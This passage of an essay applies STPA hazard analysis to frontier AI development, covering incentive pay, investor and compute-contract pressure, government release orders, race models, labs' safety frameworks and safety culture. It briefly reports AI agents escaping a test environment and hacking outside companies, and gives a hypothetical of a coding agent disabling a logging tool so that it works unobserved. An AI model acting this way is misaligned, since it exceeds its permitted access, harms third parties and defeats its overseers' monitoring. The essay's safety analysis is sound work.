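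50*r* − 5(*r* + *s* − 40)²

Each hour moved from testing to release work raises the first term by $50 and leaves the second unchanged, because the total hours stay the same. The engineer therefore does no testing, and adds hours of release work until the burden of one more, 10(*r* − 40), reaches $50, which happens at 45 hours.

| Pay | Hours of release work | Hours of safety testing |
|---|---|---|
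| Fixed salary, with a request for 25 and 15 hours | 25 | 15 |
| $1 for each hour of release work | 40.1 | 0 |
| $50 for each hour of release work | 45 | 0 |
| $50 for each hour of either, with a request for 15 hours of testing | 30 | 15 |

On a fixed salary, the engineer has no reason to prefer either task and does what the executives ask. A bonus of only $1 an hour ends the testing. A larger bonus buys more overtime but has no further effect on testing, which is already zero.

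The apparent solution in the last row requires a good measure of testing. Suppose the company's score for the engineer's testing is typically wrong by 20 hours in either direction (a standard deviation of 20). At $50 an hour, luck then moves the engineer's weekly pay up or down by about $1,000. In the model, a worker who dislikes risk needs compensation equal to half their risk aversion times the variance of their pay. With a risk aversion of 0.001 per dollar, that is ½ × 0.001 × 1,000², or $500 a week. The engineer also needs $125 for the burden of the five extra hours, so the company pays $625 for them, or $125 an hour. If an extra hour is worth less than that to the company, a fixed salary is the better choice. This is how Holmstrom and Milgrom can explain fixed wages even in jobs where employers have good measures of output and workers respond strongly to incentives.

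The fall to zero assumes that the engineer has no preference between the tasks. An engineer who cares enough about testing that $50 wouldn't make up for skipping an hour of it would still do all 15 hours, and many people who choose to work on AI safety may be like this. More generally, a reward for the measured task draws effort away from the task that nobody can measure well, unless something else keeps people working on it.

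### Where the missing effort appears

In the control structure, the lost testing appears as an unsafe control action in the loop between the team and the model. The team stops testing before it has examined the model properly. The cause is in the team's control algorithm, because its members may have an accurate picture of the model, know that their tests are thin, and still choose to spend their time on something else.

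An analyst could easily miss pay as a cause. Leveson and Thomas list training, procedures and past experience as things that may shape how people make decisions, but they don't list pay. An analyst who checked only those three would find competent staff with a good procedure. Thomas's newer version of step four is more helpful because it covers bad decisions that people make despite good information.

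The analyst may also miss the problem in the loop between the executives and the team, which contains the bonus. Step three examines one control action at a time, but the result in the model comes from the difference between two rewards, only one of which the company pays. If the diagram has no arrow for rewarding careful testing, nobody will ask what happens when that reward is absent. The analyst could simply add a list of what each team's managers ask for next to a list of what they pay for, since any task that appears only in the first list is at risk.

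Holmstrom and Milgrom also considered how to divide tasks into jobs. An employer can put easily measured tasks in one job and the rest in another, so that a strong reward for the first doesn't take effort away from the second. A frontier developer could do this by paying safety testers a fixed salary with no bonus. The testers would still need enough time with the model, which a product team rushing to meet a deadline might hand over late.

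### Investors after a share offering

Some investors' conditions are control actions too. An investor who pays the next instalment only after a product launch has a goal, receives reports and can withhold money. A shareholder who sells because growth was disappointing has no such authority over the company. The executives see the share price fall and draw their own conclusions, so an analyst would record the price as information rather than a control action.

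Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, sold shares to the public in November 2026. SAN's *Going public puts Anthropic’s safety mission under new pressure*, a news article from before the offering, predicted that it would reduce the company's reliance on single large backers such as Google and Amazon. The pressure on the company could still increase. A large backer can make a specific demand in a meeting, and an analyst can enter that demand as a control action. Thousands of small shareholders mostly affect the company through the share price, which has no single sender.

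Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a legal form that is supposed to provide some protection by requiring it to weigh shareholders' returns against a duty to develop advanced AI responsibly and for humanity's lasting good. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) notes that this could lead some investors to discount the stock. In an STPA, the duty is a constraint on the board, and the analyst should ask who would notice a breach and what they could do about it.

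Under the two-task model, the duty might come to carry less weight in everyday decisions because the share price is a precise measure that everyone sees daily, while nobody has a comparable number for responsible development. Staff who own shares also gain when the price rises. If investors react to a successful launch but not to a careful test, share ownership works like the release bonus, even though no executive designed it to.

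### A company's own commitments

Anthropic has also put itself under financial pressure by agreeing to buy computing capacity years ahead. Its amended securities filing of November 10 listed $900.9 billion in purchase and lease obligations, mostly for computing, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic's $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). Of this, $70.7 billion is due in the 12 months after September 30, 2026. The company expects to incur $451.6 billion before the end of 2030.

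The executives' signing of such a contract is a control action that an analyst can examine in step three. EconoTimes describes the capacity as secured before demand is clear, so "too early" is an obvious entry to consider. Signing too early would be unsafe if the company could pay only by releasing future models on a schedule that leaves too little time to test them.

Once signed, the contract limits later decisions because the payments are due even if the release is postponed, so delay costs more than it would have without the contract. The analyst can record this commitment as context for a later unsafe control action: the executives approve a release before testing is complete, when large payments depend on revenue from the new model. The commitment is not a "constraint" in the STPA sense of a rule that prevents a hazard, since a payment deadline may contribute to one. A one-month delay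 might matter little, because the company's existing models continue to earn money.

Some of the commitments can still change. *Anthropic reveals US$ 895.4 billion in AI commitments* (Radar Digital, 2026) reports that in an earlier version of the filing, $213.8 billion of the $895.4 billion total, just under a quarter, was subject to contractual conditions or termination rights. Where the company has a right to terminate, its executives still have a control action available, and the analyst can ask what happens if they terminate too late. For the other commitments, they may have to renegotiate with the supplier.

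The commitment also assumes that customers will buy enough of the company's products to pay for the capacity. Leveson and Thomas recommend attaching a leading indicator to such assumptions, meaning a warning sign that an assumption is broken or weakening. A useful indicator would be the share of next year's payments that the company expects to cover with revenue from models that haven't yet passed their safety tests. As that share rises, more money depends on each safety decision.

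Leveson and Thomas add that managers also need a process for acting on the change once they detect it. A board could decide in advance that, if the indicator passes a certain level, it will raise money or give up capacity before it considers shortening any tests.

An analyst should therefore make all three entries. The control action covers the decision to sign, the context covers the decisions that follow, and the assumption shows when to review them.

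### An order to Anthropic and a request to OpenAI

Governments can also pressure a developer in more than one way. On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed an executive order for a framework under which AI companies could voluntarily give the government access to powerful models for up to 30 days before release. The order disclaimed any mandatory licensing. According to Just Security, a legal publication, the administration would have needed a new law or existing authority from Congress to create mandatory licensing lawfully.

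Ten days later, the Commerce Department told Anthropic to deny foreign nationals access to two of its top models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that Commerce used an "is informed" letter, a confidential notice to one company that it now needs a licence to export something. Anthropic had no way to sort its users by nationality in real time, so it shut the models down for everyone. The administration lifted the controls nearly three weeks later, after Anthropic agreed to additional safeguards, according to *Why Washington’s AI Export Control Couldn’t Hold* (2026).

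STPA handles this order well because it has a sender, a recipient and a date. The order also illustrates a loss scenario in which the recipient can't carry out a command as intended. Commerce's instruction covered some users, but Anthropic's access system could only apply it to all of them. An analyst studying the order beforehand would have had to ask what the access system could do.

Later the same month, the White House's cybersecurity and science policy offices asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) describes this as the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch.

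Quartz (2026) reported that OpenAI began with about 20 partners and that its chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff the government was approving access "customer by customer". Roytburg and Nolan (2026) write in *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* that OpenAI shared customers' names and the government gave feedback.

An analyst can enter both as control actions by a government that wants to keep hacking tools away from hostile users.

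| | Order to Anthropic | Request to OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Controller | Commerce Department | Two White House offices |
| Control action | Require a licence for access by foreign nationals | Ask for a limited release and comment on the customers |
| Unsafe when given | The company can't separate foreign users from others | Security teams outside the approved group need the model to find and repair flaws |
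| Unsafe when it lasts too long | The company's safeguards are already adequate | Testing has already shown that the safeguards are adequate |
| Feedback needed | What the company's access system can do | Test results, and reports from those who are waiting |

OpenAI itself argued that this kind of process keeps the best tools from cyber defenders, among others, and should not become the long-term default.

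A different analyst might take the word "request" literally and label the arrow to OpenAI "other information". Leveson and Thomas's reassurance that labelling mistakes matter little is weaker here, because in step four the analyst looks for faulty information. A request can be clear and arrive on time, and still do harm by keeping a useful model from defenders. In step three the analyst would consider that possibility directly, but only for an arrow labelled as a control action.

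### What makes a request binding

The wording of an official message is a poor guide to its force. Commerce's order was formal, but the Harvard Law Review essay considers its legal basis novel and uncertain. Commerce cited a rule about military-intelligence uses in a defined set of countries, including Russia and China, but applied the restriction to foreign nationals in general. It is also doubtful that a person who queries a model receives an export, because the model's code and learned parameters stay with the company. A lawsuit filed on June 23 challenged the order, but Anthropic had already withdrawn the models.

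OpenAI described its limited release as voluntary. In the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, Adam Conner argues that the export controls on Anthropic, imposed two weeks earlier, were an implicit threat to every other developer. OpenAI gave a milder reason, saying it saw the limited preview as the strongest path to broader availability within weeks. OpenAI's behavior is consistent with Conner's explanation, but also with wanting good relations with officials while they were writing the rules. An analysis in Lawfare says the government reportedly had no plans for similar controls on models with comparable hacking abilities, although OpenAI could hardly rely on that.

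Like the bonus, a request of this kind works through the recipient's own choice. The company compares what it would lose by agreeing with what it would lose if the government responded to a refusal, multiplied by the chance of that response. The events of that summer give a rough idea of the possible losses. The administration cleared GPT-5.6 for a broad launch by July 8, 12 days after the limited preview began, while Anthropic's models were unavailable for nearly 20 days.

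If a day of limited preview cost a company as much as a day under an order, refusal would make sense only while the chance of an order was below about 60 percent. The true threshold was probably lower, because a limited preview still serves some customers and OpenAI had no guarantee that an order against it would end so soon.

The White House offices made the request, but Commerce had the power that made it hard to refuse. In the diagram, the arrow for the request therefore starts at one box but gets its force from another. An analyst should record Commerce's power next to the request and review the entry whenever that power changes. For example, if a court ruled that using a model over the internet is not an export, the government's future requests would be easier to refuse, even if the wording stayed the same.

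A company can also challenge a formal order in court. By contrast, Roytburg and Nolan report critics' complaints that the informal system has no published criteria and no appeal process. The administration reportedly finished its voluntary framework in August but declined to publish it. In October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) pointed out that it was still unclear which models the framework covered.

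This leaves the government's decision rules out of the analyst's control structure. Developers without access to those rules have to guess what officials would object to, and may hold back a harmless model or take silence as permission to launch a dangerous one.

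## Competition as an influence without a controller

The White House offices that wrote to OpenAI wanted the company to take a specific action, so an analyst can treat their request as a control action. A rival that launches a model, however, is trying to win customers. The launch may lead another developer to cut weeks of safety testing, but it does not meet Leveson and Thomas's test for a control action because the rival has no authority over that developer.

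The exclusion has a practical drawback. The obvious safety rule would forbid the rival from launching while the developer is still testing, but nobody inside the developer can enforce it. Each company also puts pressure on the others, so no single company belongs at the top of the diagram.

### A race between two teams

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple model of how competition can make everyone less safe even when nobody is in charge. Several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum *µ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins, so precautions slow a team down. When *µ* is large, capability mostly decides the race, but when *µ* is small, a team can gain a lot by taking fewer precautions.

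The winner's project succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between teams. If *e* = 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams, neither knows how capable anyone is, and both choose the same *s*. Each wins half the time. If one team lowers its safety by a small amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*µ*. Winning instead of losing is worth *s* − *s*(1 − *e*), or *se*, so the team gains *εse*/*µ*. The cost is the extra risk in the half of cases it would have won anyway, which is *ε*/2. Neither team wants to change its safety level when the gain equals the cost:

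*se*/*µ* = 1/2, so *s* = *µ*/(2*e*)

If the formula gives more than 1, both teams choose complete safety. With *µ* = 1 and *e* = 1, they choose *s* = 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50 percent.

The race halves each team's chance of a successful project, from 50 percent if both teams choose complete safety to 25 percent. But complete safety doesn't last, because a team can gain by cutting its own. If it goes from 1 to 0.9 while the other stays at 1, its chance of winning rises from 50 to 59.5 percent, and its chance of a successful project rises from 50 to about 54 percent.

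The formulas also cover more teams, less enmity and better information. With *µ* = 1, they give these chances of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

In every row, the race is safest when no team knows any team's capability, including its own. With two teams and an enmity of 0.5, however, knowing everyone's capability is less dangerous than each team knowing only its own. A team that knows it is weak takes more risks to compensate, and a leader that knows a rival is close behind cuts its precautions to stay ahead. This fits poorly with STPA, which looks for the causes of bad decisions in wrong, late or missing information, because in this model accurate and prompt information makes decisions worse.

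### Models in which rivals can respond

Teams in this model choose once and never see the effect of their choice on the others. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), two firms can instead change speed at any time. Safety research advances at a fixed rate, and once the more advanced firm gets ahead of it, a disaster can occur that ends both firms' profits.

Racing is then only one possible outcome. At low risk, both firms race. At intermediate risk, the same two firms could end up racing or pacing, which means staying close to what safety research can support. At high risk, pacing can last but permanent racing can't. Under pacing, a firm that has fallen behind races to catch up, while the leader stops at a chosen distance and waits.

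As a rough example, suppose safety research advances at half the firms' top speed, and profits grow by 10 percent a year when both firms race. Keeping pace with safety research then lowers growth by 5 percentage points, so the pacing strategy works only if racing carries a disaster risk of at least about 5 percent a year.

In this model, Fudenberg and Koh find that pacing is harder to sustain when firms can hide their internal capabilities, because a firm that cheats can build a larger lead before its rival reacts. Knowledge of capabilities can be dangerous when developers gamble only once, but useful when they can respond to one another's moves. Frontier developers release models every few months, so their situation is closer to the second case, although a sudden jump in capability could make one round decisive.

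Other writers disagree about whether a developer that cares about disaster has any reason to slow down. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), the shared catastrophe cancels out of each side's decision, so each side decides based on its fear of coming second. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) rejects the claim that racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most of what people can, is the best choice whatever the other side does, partly because racing makes opponents more likely to race too. The disagreement depends largely on whether one side's restraint changes the chance of disaster. If a rival would cause the same disaster anyway, a developer that holds back gives up the prize without reducing the risk.

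Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, quantifies a middle case with three companies. Each company chooses how much of its computing power to use for making models more capable during a dangerous period, which starts when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field.

| | Computing power spent on capability research | Length of the period | Chance of catastrophe |
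|---|---|---|---|
| Three companies race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Two companies race | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| One of three slows alone | 0.06%, while its rivals spend 35% | Differs by company | 57% |
| All three follow a common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

Companies under the common rule accept another month of delay if it cuts the accumulated hazard by at least 0.25 percent, enough to offset the losses from waiting. A racing company requires a cut of 8.25 percent. It adds 0.5 percentage points because it counts only a third of the danger its own speed creates, and 7.5 because it could lose the market to a rival. A company that slows down alone achieves 27 percent of what the common rule would.

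Gan took the 75 percent figure from another group's scenario and fitted the model so that racing companies would spend half their computing power on research. The table is therefore an illustration, not a forecast. If the risk at full speed is 25 percent, the common rule still cuts it to about 4 percent, but the fear of losing the market explains less of the difference.

### Players in an experimental race

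People may not behave like the firms in these models, so *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) tested pairs of participants in a race game. In each round, each player chose Safe development, which moved them 1 step, or Unsafe development, which moved them 1.5. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20 percent chance of ending after each one. Unsafe choices raised the risk that a player who won or tied would suffer a setback, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent.

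*Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) puts language models in the same game and lists the payoffs for each round. Against a Safe rival, a player received 2.4 for choosing Unsafe and 1.0 for choosing Safe. Against an Unsafe rival, the payoffs were 2.0 and 0.6. Unsafe therefore always yielded 1.4 more in the round, and the later setback was its only disadvantage.

The researchers had predicted that a higher maximum risk would make people more careful, and that people's general attitude to risk would predict their choices. The data supported neither prediction. In an unplanned analysis, the rival's last move was the best predictor of a player's choice. For a player who was level in the race and had just chosen Safe, the odds of choosing Unsafe were almost twice as high if the rival had just chosen Unsafe. The effect of falling behind, which gave the paper its title, was less certain. It was statistically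 significant in only one of the two fullest models.

The setback in this game hurt only the player who had taken the risks, whereas a dangerous AI model can harm everyone. So the experiment is better evidence that people copy a rival's risky moves than of how they behave when a disaster would harm other people too.

### One launch, four encodings

Suppose a developer has planned six weeks of internal tests for its next model. In the second week, a rival launches a comparable model, and the developer's executives cut the tests to three weeks. The hazard is that the public gets a model with a dangerous capability that the developer hasn't found. An analyst can represent the rival's launch in an STPA in at least four ways, and each leads to different recommendations.

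An analyst can treat competition as an input to the executives' process model. Leveson and Thomas let a process model include predictions and beliefs about the environment, so it can include beliefs about rivals. The unsafe control action is the executives' order to stop testing before the team has checked for dangerous capabilities. In step four, the analyst might find that the executives mistook a rival's limited preview for a full launch, or overestimated how many customers would leave in three weeks. Somebody outside the product team must therefore confirm what the rival has released, and before the executives change the schedule, they must see which tests they would lose.

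This encoding works well for mistakes, but it can hide the case in the race model, where the executives are right that the rival's model is as good as theirs, that customers are leaving, and that a shorter test is the profitable choice. Better information won't help, so the company needs a decision rule, such as a minimum test period that executives can't shorten in response to news about a rival. An analyst who looks only for false beliefs won't propose such a rule.

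The analyst can treat competition as an assumption about the environment, namely that no rival will launch a comparable model during the six-week test period. The company then watches for signs of a launch. It can also decide in advance what happens to the test period if the assumption fails, because executives will choose more calmly then than on the day a rival announces a model.

But the rival is now treated as outside the system, like rain on the runway. Unlike rain, a rival may respond to a three-week test by cutting its own tests to two weeks, and the analysis can't represent that reaction.

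An analyst can draw competition as information arrows between two peer companies, one in each direction. The analyst can then follow the whole loop, in which one company's launch leads the other to shorten its tests and launch sooner, which puts pressure on the first. The arrows also help the analyst spot missing information. A launch date is public, but the length of the tests behind it may not be, so executives may wrongly assume that a rival hurried. An obvious requirement is that developers publish how long they tested and what they found.

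Step three does not cover these arrows, and the diagram does not show who could make both companies publish. If only one publishes, its rival may only learn how much time it has.

**As a process without a controller.** The fourth encoding treats the whole industry as the process that needs control. Leveson and Thomas say that a process may have no controller, and they explain air traffic control in much this way. If every airline flew whenever and wherever it liked, too many aircraft would try to land at the same airport at 5 pm. No airline can fix this by improving its own schedule, so a controller above them manages both safety and the flow of traffic.

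The analyst draws an empty box above the developers for the missing controller and asks what that controller should do. It might set a minimum test period for every comparable model. Step three then applies in full, and the unsafe cases are that nobody sets the minimum when several launches are close together, or that it comes after the launches, lapses before testing is complete or binds only some of the companies. A new hazard is that the industry as a whole releases dangerous capabilities faster than anyone can test them or prepare defences.

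This is the only one of the four that yields a requirement for the race itself. An analyst would learn little from it about the meeting where the executives cut the tests, or about the bonuses and budgets that influenced them. A company may also never draw the box, because a single developer does not control its industry and would probably leave the market outside the system's boundary. A legislature would have more reason to include it.

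Their checklist is only a weak prompt. It includes a check that every controlled *physical* process has a controller, with a missing controller treated as a likely mistake, but an analyst would have to extend that check to a market. For a developer's launch, the first and fourth encodings are the most useful pair, because the first covers a decision that somebody can change this week and the fourth explains why the same decision will come up again at the next launch.

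### Rivals in the companies' own rules

Frontier developers publish safety frameworks that specify which tests and safeguards a dangerous model needs. These frameworks are the closest thing to a written control algorithm for releasing a model. The 2025 versions from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all let other developers' conduct affect each company's precautions.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework allowed the company to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first confirm that the risks had really changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly and judge that it did not meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy said the company might lower its required safeguards if another developer had reached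 a dangerous level of capability, or was about to, without equivalent protection. Anthropic reasoned that it would then add little to the danger, and promised in that case to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework was less specific and said the company's adoption of the framework's measures might depend on whether other organizations adopted similar ones.

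These clauses document the role of competition in the control algorithm, so an analyst doesn't have to guess at it. The analyst can ask who decides that a rival's safeguards are inadequate, what evidence they use, and whether the company would raise its requirements again if the rival improved. The last question matters because if requirements are never raised again, the clauses can only lower standards.

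The clauses also interact. If two companies each lower their safeguards because the other has, both can end up with very few. OpenAI's condition would prevent this if every developer adopted it, since two companies can't each have stronger safeguards than the other. But if one developer doesn't adopt it, that developer can lower its safeguards a long way, and the others then need only slightly stronger ones.

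### When safety sells

Competition can also push companies towards more testing. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* (2026), argues that the companies massively underinvest in safety even for their own self-interest, and that investing more would increase adoption and sales. The race model can't show this effect because it doesn't include customers. If buyers prefer a dependable model, a rival's good safety record is a reason to test more. The experiment is consistent with this, since a Safe move by the rival made players more likely to switch to Safe.

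How much competition rewards safety depends on what buyers can see and whom the danger affects. A business will notice if an AI agent deletes its files, and may switch suppliers. It is much less likely to notice that the same model would help a stranger make a weapon, and it would bear only a small part of the harm. Competition is therefore likely to improve reliability more than protection against rare disasters.

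Extra safety work can also encourage speed. In Gan's model, raising the share of computing power that each of the three companies uses for safety from 5 to 25 percent leads them to increase capability research from 50 to 75 percent. The chance of catastrophe still falls, from 75 to about 54 percent, but the faster race offsets part of the benefit.

### Filling the empty box

In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of frontier developers signed "Pacing the Frontier", an open letter to the US government. They included senior executives, according to *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026). The signatories say each company is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone, and they ask the government to support an international effort to build the tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

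The letter's signatories want ways to check what developers are doing and to slow them if necessary, which in STPA terms are sensors and actuators. They are not asking anyone to slow down yet, but they want these tools built before anybody decides when to use them. Mowshowitz supports this order because there may be no time to build the tools once they are needed. He also quotes Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who thought the letter understated the danger. By one count he reproduces, the signatories made up 9.8 percent of Anthropic's staff, 3.3 percent of OpenAI's and 1.9 percent of Google DeepMind's.

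Companies can sometimes pause training on their own. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused its own model training that month, after its agents had escaped a test environment and hacked at least two other companies. However, a serious incident of its own gives a company a strong reason to pause, and a common rule would have to work before one happened.

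The next attempt at joint action was the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed on September 29. Gan describes it as four layers of safety controls: internal monitoring, an internal team to check it, an outside auditor and an independent board committee. The accord is voluntary, carries no penalties and does not limit speed. In Gan's model, it can lower the risk through better safety work, but each company gains as much as before from going faster.

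Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, went further in November with *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which calls for a law that would require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside the companies, and give the government power to block risky training. The law would also make a company wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. In *AI: Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027*, Parekh (2026) calls this wait a speed limit on AI that builds AI, and notes that Anthropic already observes a 14-day wait.

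A mandatory wait is a control action with a definite length, so STPA's third step suits it well. The wait might not start because the company classified a much stronger model as a small improvement. It might end on day 90 while evaluators are still investigating a strange result. It could also do harm by delaying a stronger model that the company needs to fix a security flaw. A rule that binds only American companies leaves the pressure from foreign rivals in place.

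Most of these failures depend on measurement, and the tools for it may not exist yet. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) found this gap in a separate OpenAI proposal, which specified in much more detail how federal rules would override state ones than how to measure the danger, where to set the thresholds or who would assess it. A controller with legal authority but no reliable feedback could stop a company but would not know when to do so.

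The reverse is a controller that can observe a company but can't act on what it finds. Amodei compared outside monitoring of Anthropic by METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, to bank supervision. *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) replies that bank regulators have an effect only because serious government penalties stand behind them. An analyst who places METR above Anthropic in the control structure should therefore check what happens when Anthropic ignores METR.

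Amodei's plan faces opposition in Washington and elsewhere, and *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports an unfavorable reception outside Anthropic. *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* (Londono, 2026) says the new Congress wants stricter rules, but a bill would have to survive a veto from an administration that prefers light regulation. For now, the box above the industry in the control structure contains a voluntary accord and the government's case-by-case requests.

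### The charge of regulatory capture

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry shapes its regulator to suit itself. The suspicion extends beyond the administration's side. In *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI*, Noah (2026) thinks Trump is foolish to say that AI needs no regulation, but also warns against leaving the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, written after Amodei's first essay on pacing in September, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives can cause a race to the bottom. He adds that Anthropic was winning that race and preparing to sell shares at the time.

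STPA can represent regulatory capture quite precisely, as a controller (the regulator) that gets its feedback, its experts and perhaps its decision rules from the companies it controls. The regulator might then approve a large developer's model based on that developer's own tests, or require a small developer whose model poses little danger to run tests that only the largest companies can afford. The resulting safety requirements are that the regulator use evidence from people the companies don't pay, and that it set thresholds according to what a model can do rather than who made it. These requirements would improve Amodei's plan even if his motives are what he says they are.

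Even if everyone is sincere, reducing the danger may mean reducing competition. In the race model, fewer teams usually means less danger, and Armstrong and colleagues suggest encouraging groups to merge. In Gan's baseline, going from three racing companies to two cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 53 percent. A rule could therefore make the race safer by driving out small competitors, which is what its critics fear. Neither model includes higher prices or the political power of the remaining companies, so they can't be used to decide whether the added safety is worth those harms.

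## Culture, norms and informal communication

Executives usually know when they are reacting to a rival's launch, which has a date. People inside a developer also respond to things that nobody announced. They learn which worries their manager takes seriously, how certain they need to be before raising a problem, and what happened to the last person who delayed a release. No controller issues these lessons, so an analyst can't easily draw them as arrows in a control structure. Researchers who use STPA have tried to include them through interviews, lists of prompts, and a separate category for influences that build up slowly.

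### How culture affects a control loop

Leveson and Thomas adopt the psychologist Edgar Schein's definition of organizational culture as the shared values and deep assumptions on which a group bases its decisions. *Safety Culture*, a National Academies chapter on the offshore oil industry, explains Schein's three levels of culture. Artifacts are things a visitor can see, such as how people dress. Espoused values are what members say they believe. Basic assumptions are beliefs the group learned while solving earlier problems and now takes for granted.

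At a frontier developer, an artifact might be an office screen that counts down to the next launch. An espoused value might be a statement in the published policy that safety comes first. A basic assumption might be that problems found late in testing always turn out to be minor. Staff may have come to believe this because it was true of the company's first five models.

Such assumptions affect what people report upward. In *Engineering a Safety Culture*, Reason lists common reasons people don't report incidents: the extra work, doubt that managers will act, a wish to forget what happened, and above all fear of reprisals. A loss scenario could begin with an evaluator who sees a new model break into a simulated power company's network in two of 40 attempts. Her manager sent back her last warning and asked whether she was certain, so this time she writes "inconclusive". Her team leader leaves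 inconclusive results off the summary for the executives, who approve the release. Everyone has followed the reporting procedure and the summary arrives on time, so an analyst who checks only whether the feedback arrived will find nothing wrong.

Culture also affects what people believe about risk, which is part of their process model. Suppose a monitor warns the safety team that an AI coding agent has switched off a logging tool. The warning is accurate, but the last 30 warnings of this kind came from faults in the monitor, and new members learn to clear these warnings in their first week. The team clears this one too and leaves the agent's access unchanged, although the agent is now working unobserved.

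Finally, culture can determine how the control algorithm ranks conflicting goals. For example, a product head knows that a serious safety question is still open, and written policy requires him to delay the launch. He keeps the date because he has never seen anyone miss one and then get the next big project. According to the National Academies, workers judge a company's real priorities by what managers do when production and safety conflict, regardless of formal policy. Employees who see him keep the date therefore learn that the schedule takes priority over safety.

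These scenarios need different fixes. The evaluator's executives need the raw count of two in 40, the safety team needs an outsider to recheck a sample of the warnings it clears, and somebody other than the product head should decide about the delay. An analyst who gave "poor safety culture" as the cause of all three would miss these differences.

The analyst also needs to say which group's culture they mean. The National Academies note that professions, departments and levels of management often have distinct cultures, and that senior executives consistently rate their organization's safety culture more highly than middle managers and frontline staff do. An analyst who interviews only the executives of a frontier developer will probably get a more favorable account of its safety culture than its evaluators would give.

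### From interviews to a control structure

In their chapter on analyzing organizations, Leveson and Thomas address culture before drawing a diagram. Their example is an engineering company that wants to deliver good products on time and within budget. They built the example from generic findings because their results from real companies are confidential.

The analysts first interview managers, engineers and, if possible, customers. They explain their aims, promise anonymity, ask simple questions and let the interviewee guide the conversation. In the example, people complain that business strategy overrides technical judgment when the schedule is tight, and that engineers have no independent way to raise a risk. The analysts then explain what they mean by culture and ask what should change. Typical answers are that the company should care less about the schedule, be able to say no to customers,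 and stop blaming people who report bad news.

Next, the analysts restate these answers as cultural principles, which are beliefs that the organization ought to share. One is that technical decisions are better when made independently of decisions about running the project. Leaders and engineers review the list until they agree on it. The analysts then turn each principle into requirements, such as "engineers must have independent paths for raising technical risks."

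The analysts model the control structure only at this stage. They identify who is responsible for each requirement and record a weakness wherever nobody is responsible or the arrangement doesn't work. They can then apply STPA to the parts that remain puzzling. If managers keep neglecting risks, for example, the analysts list possible causes, such as poor training, wrong information and "a culture that emphasizes positivity and not potential risks". Leveson and Thomas suggest a further study to find out which of these causes apply to the company.

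Culture enters the procedure twice, as a source of requirements before the modelling and as a possible cause after it. It is never treated as a control action, so the analyst does not ask in step three when a culture of positivity would be unsafe. This is consistent with the test for control, since no one issues a culture. But leaving culture out of step three makes the interviews essential, and an analyst who follows only the four basic steps of STPA will not conduct any.

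In interviews, people can describe the changes they want but not their basic assumptions, which they no longer notice. Questions about particular events may reveal more than questions about values. For example, an interviewer at a frontier developer could ask when somebody last delayed a release, what evidence the delay required, and what that person works on now.

The principles can also fail if they are untrue. The first one in the example is that more safety lowers costs and raises profits in the long term. A developer that loses customers to a faster rival may find otherwise, and its staff will trust that experience over the principle. A principle such as "we accept a later launch when a serious question is open" may hold up better, because it includes the commercial drawback of safety.

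Leveson and Thomas doubt that a staff survey can replace all this. They report that industries have had little success with general warning signs, including surveys of employees' beliefs, and they prefer to monitor the specific assumptions behind a company's own safety controls.

### Nine guidewords

Analysts can also use nine guidewords as prompts, each naming a kind of circumstance that might explain a bad decision. The guidewords come from SHOW, an extension of STPA that Stringfellow (2010) developed in *Accident Analysis and Hazard Analysis for Human and Organizational Factors*, an MIT thesis that Leveson supervised.

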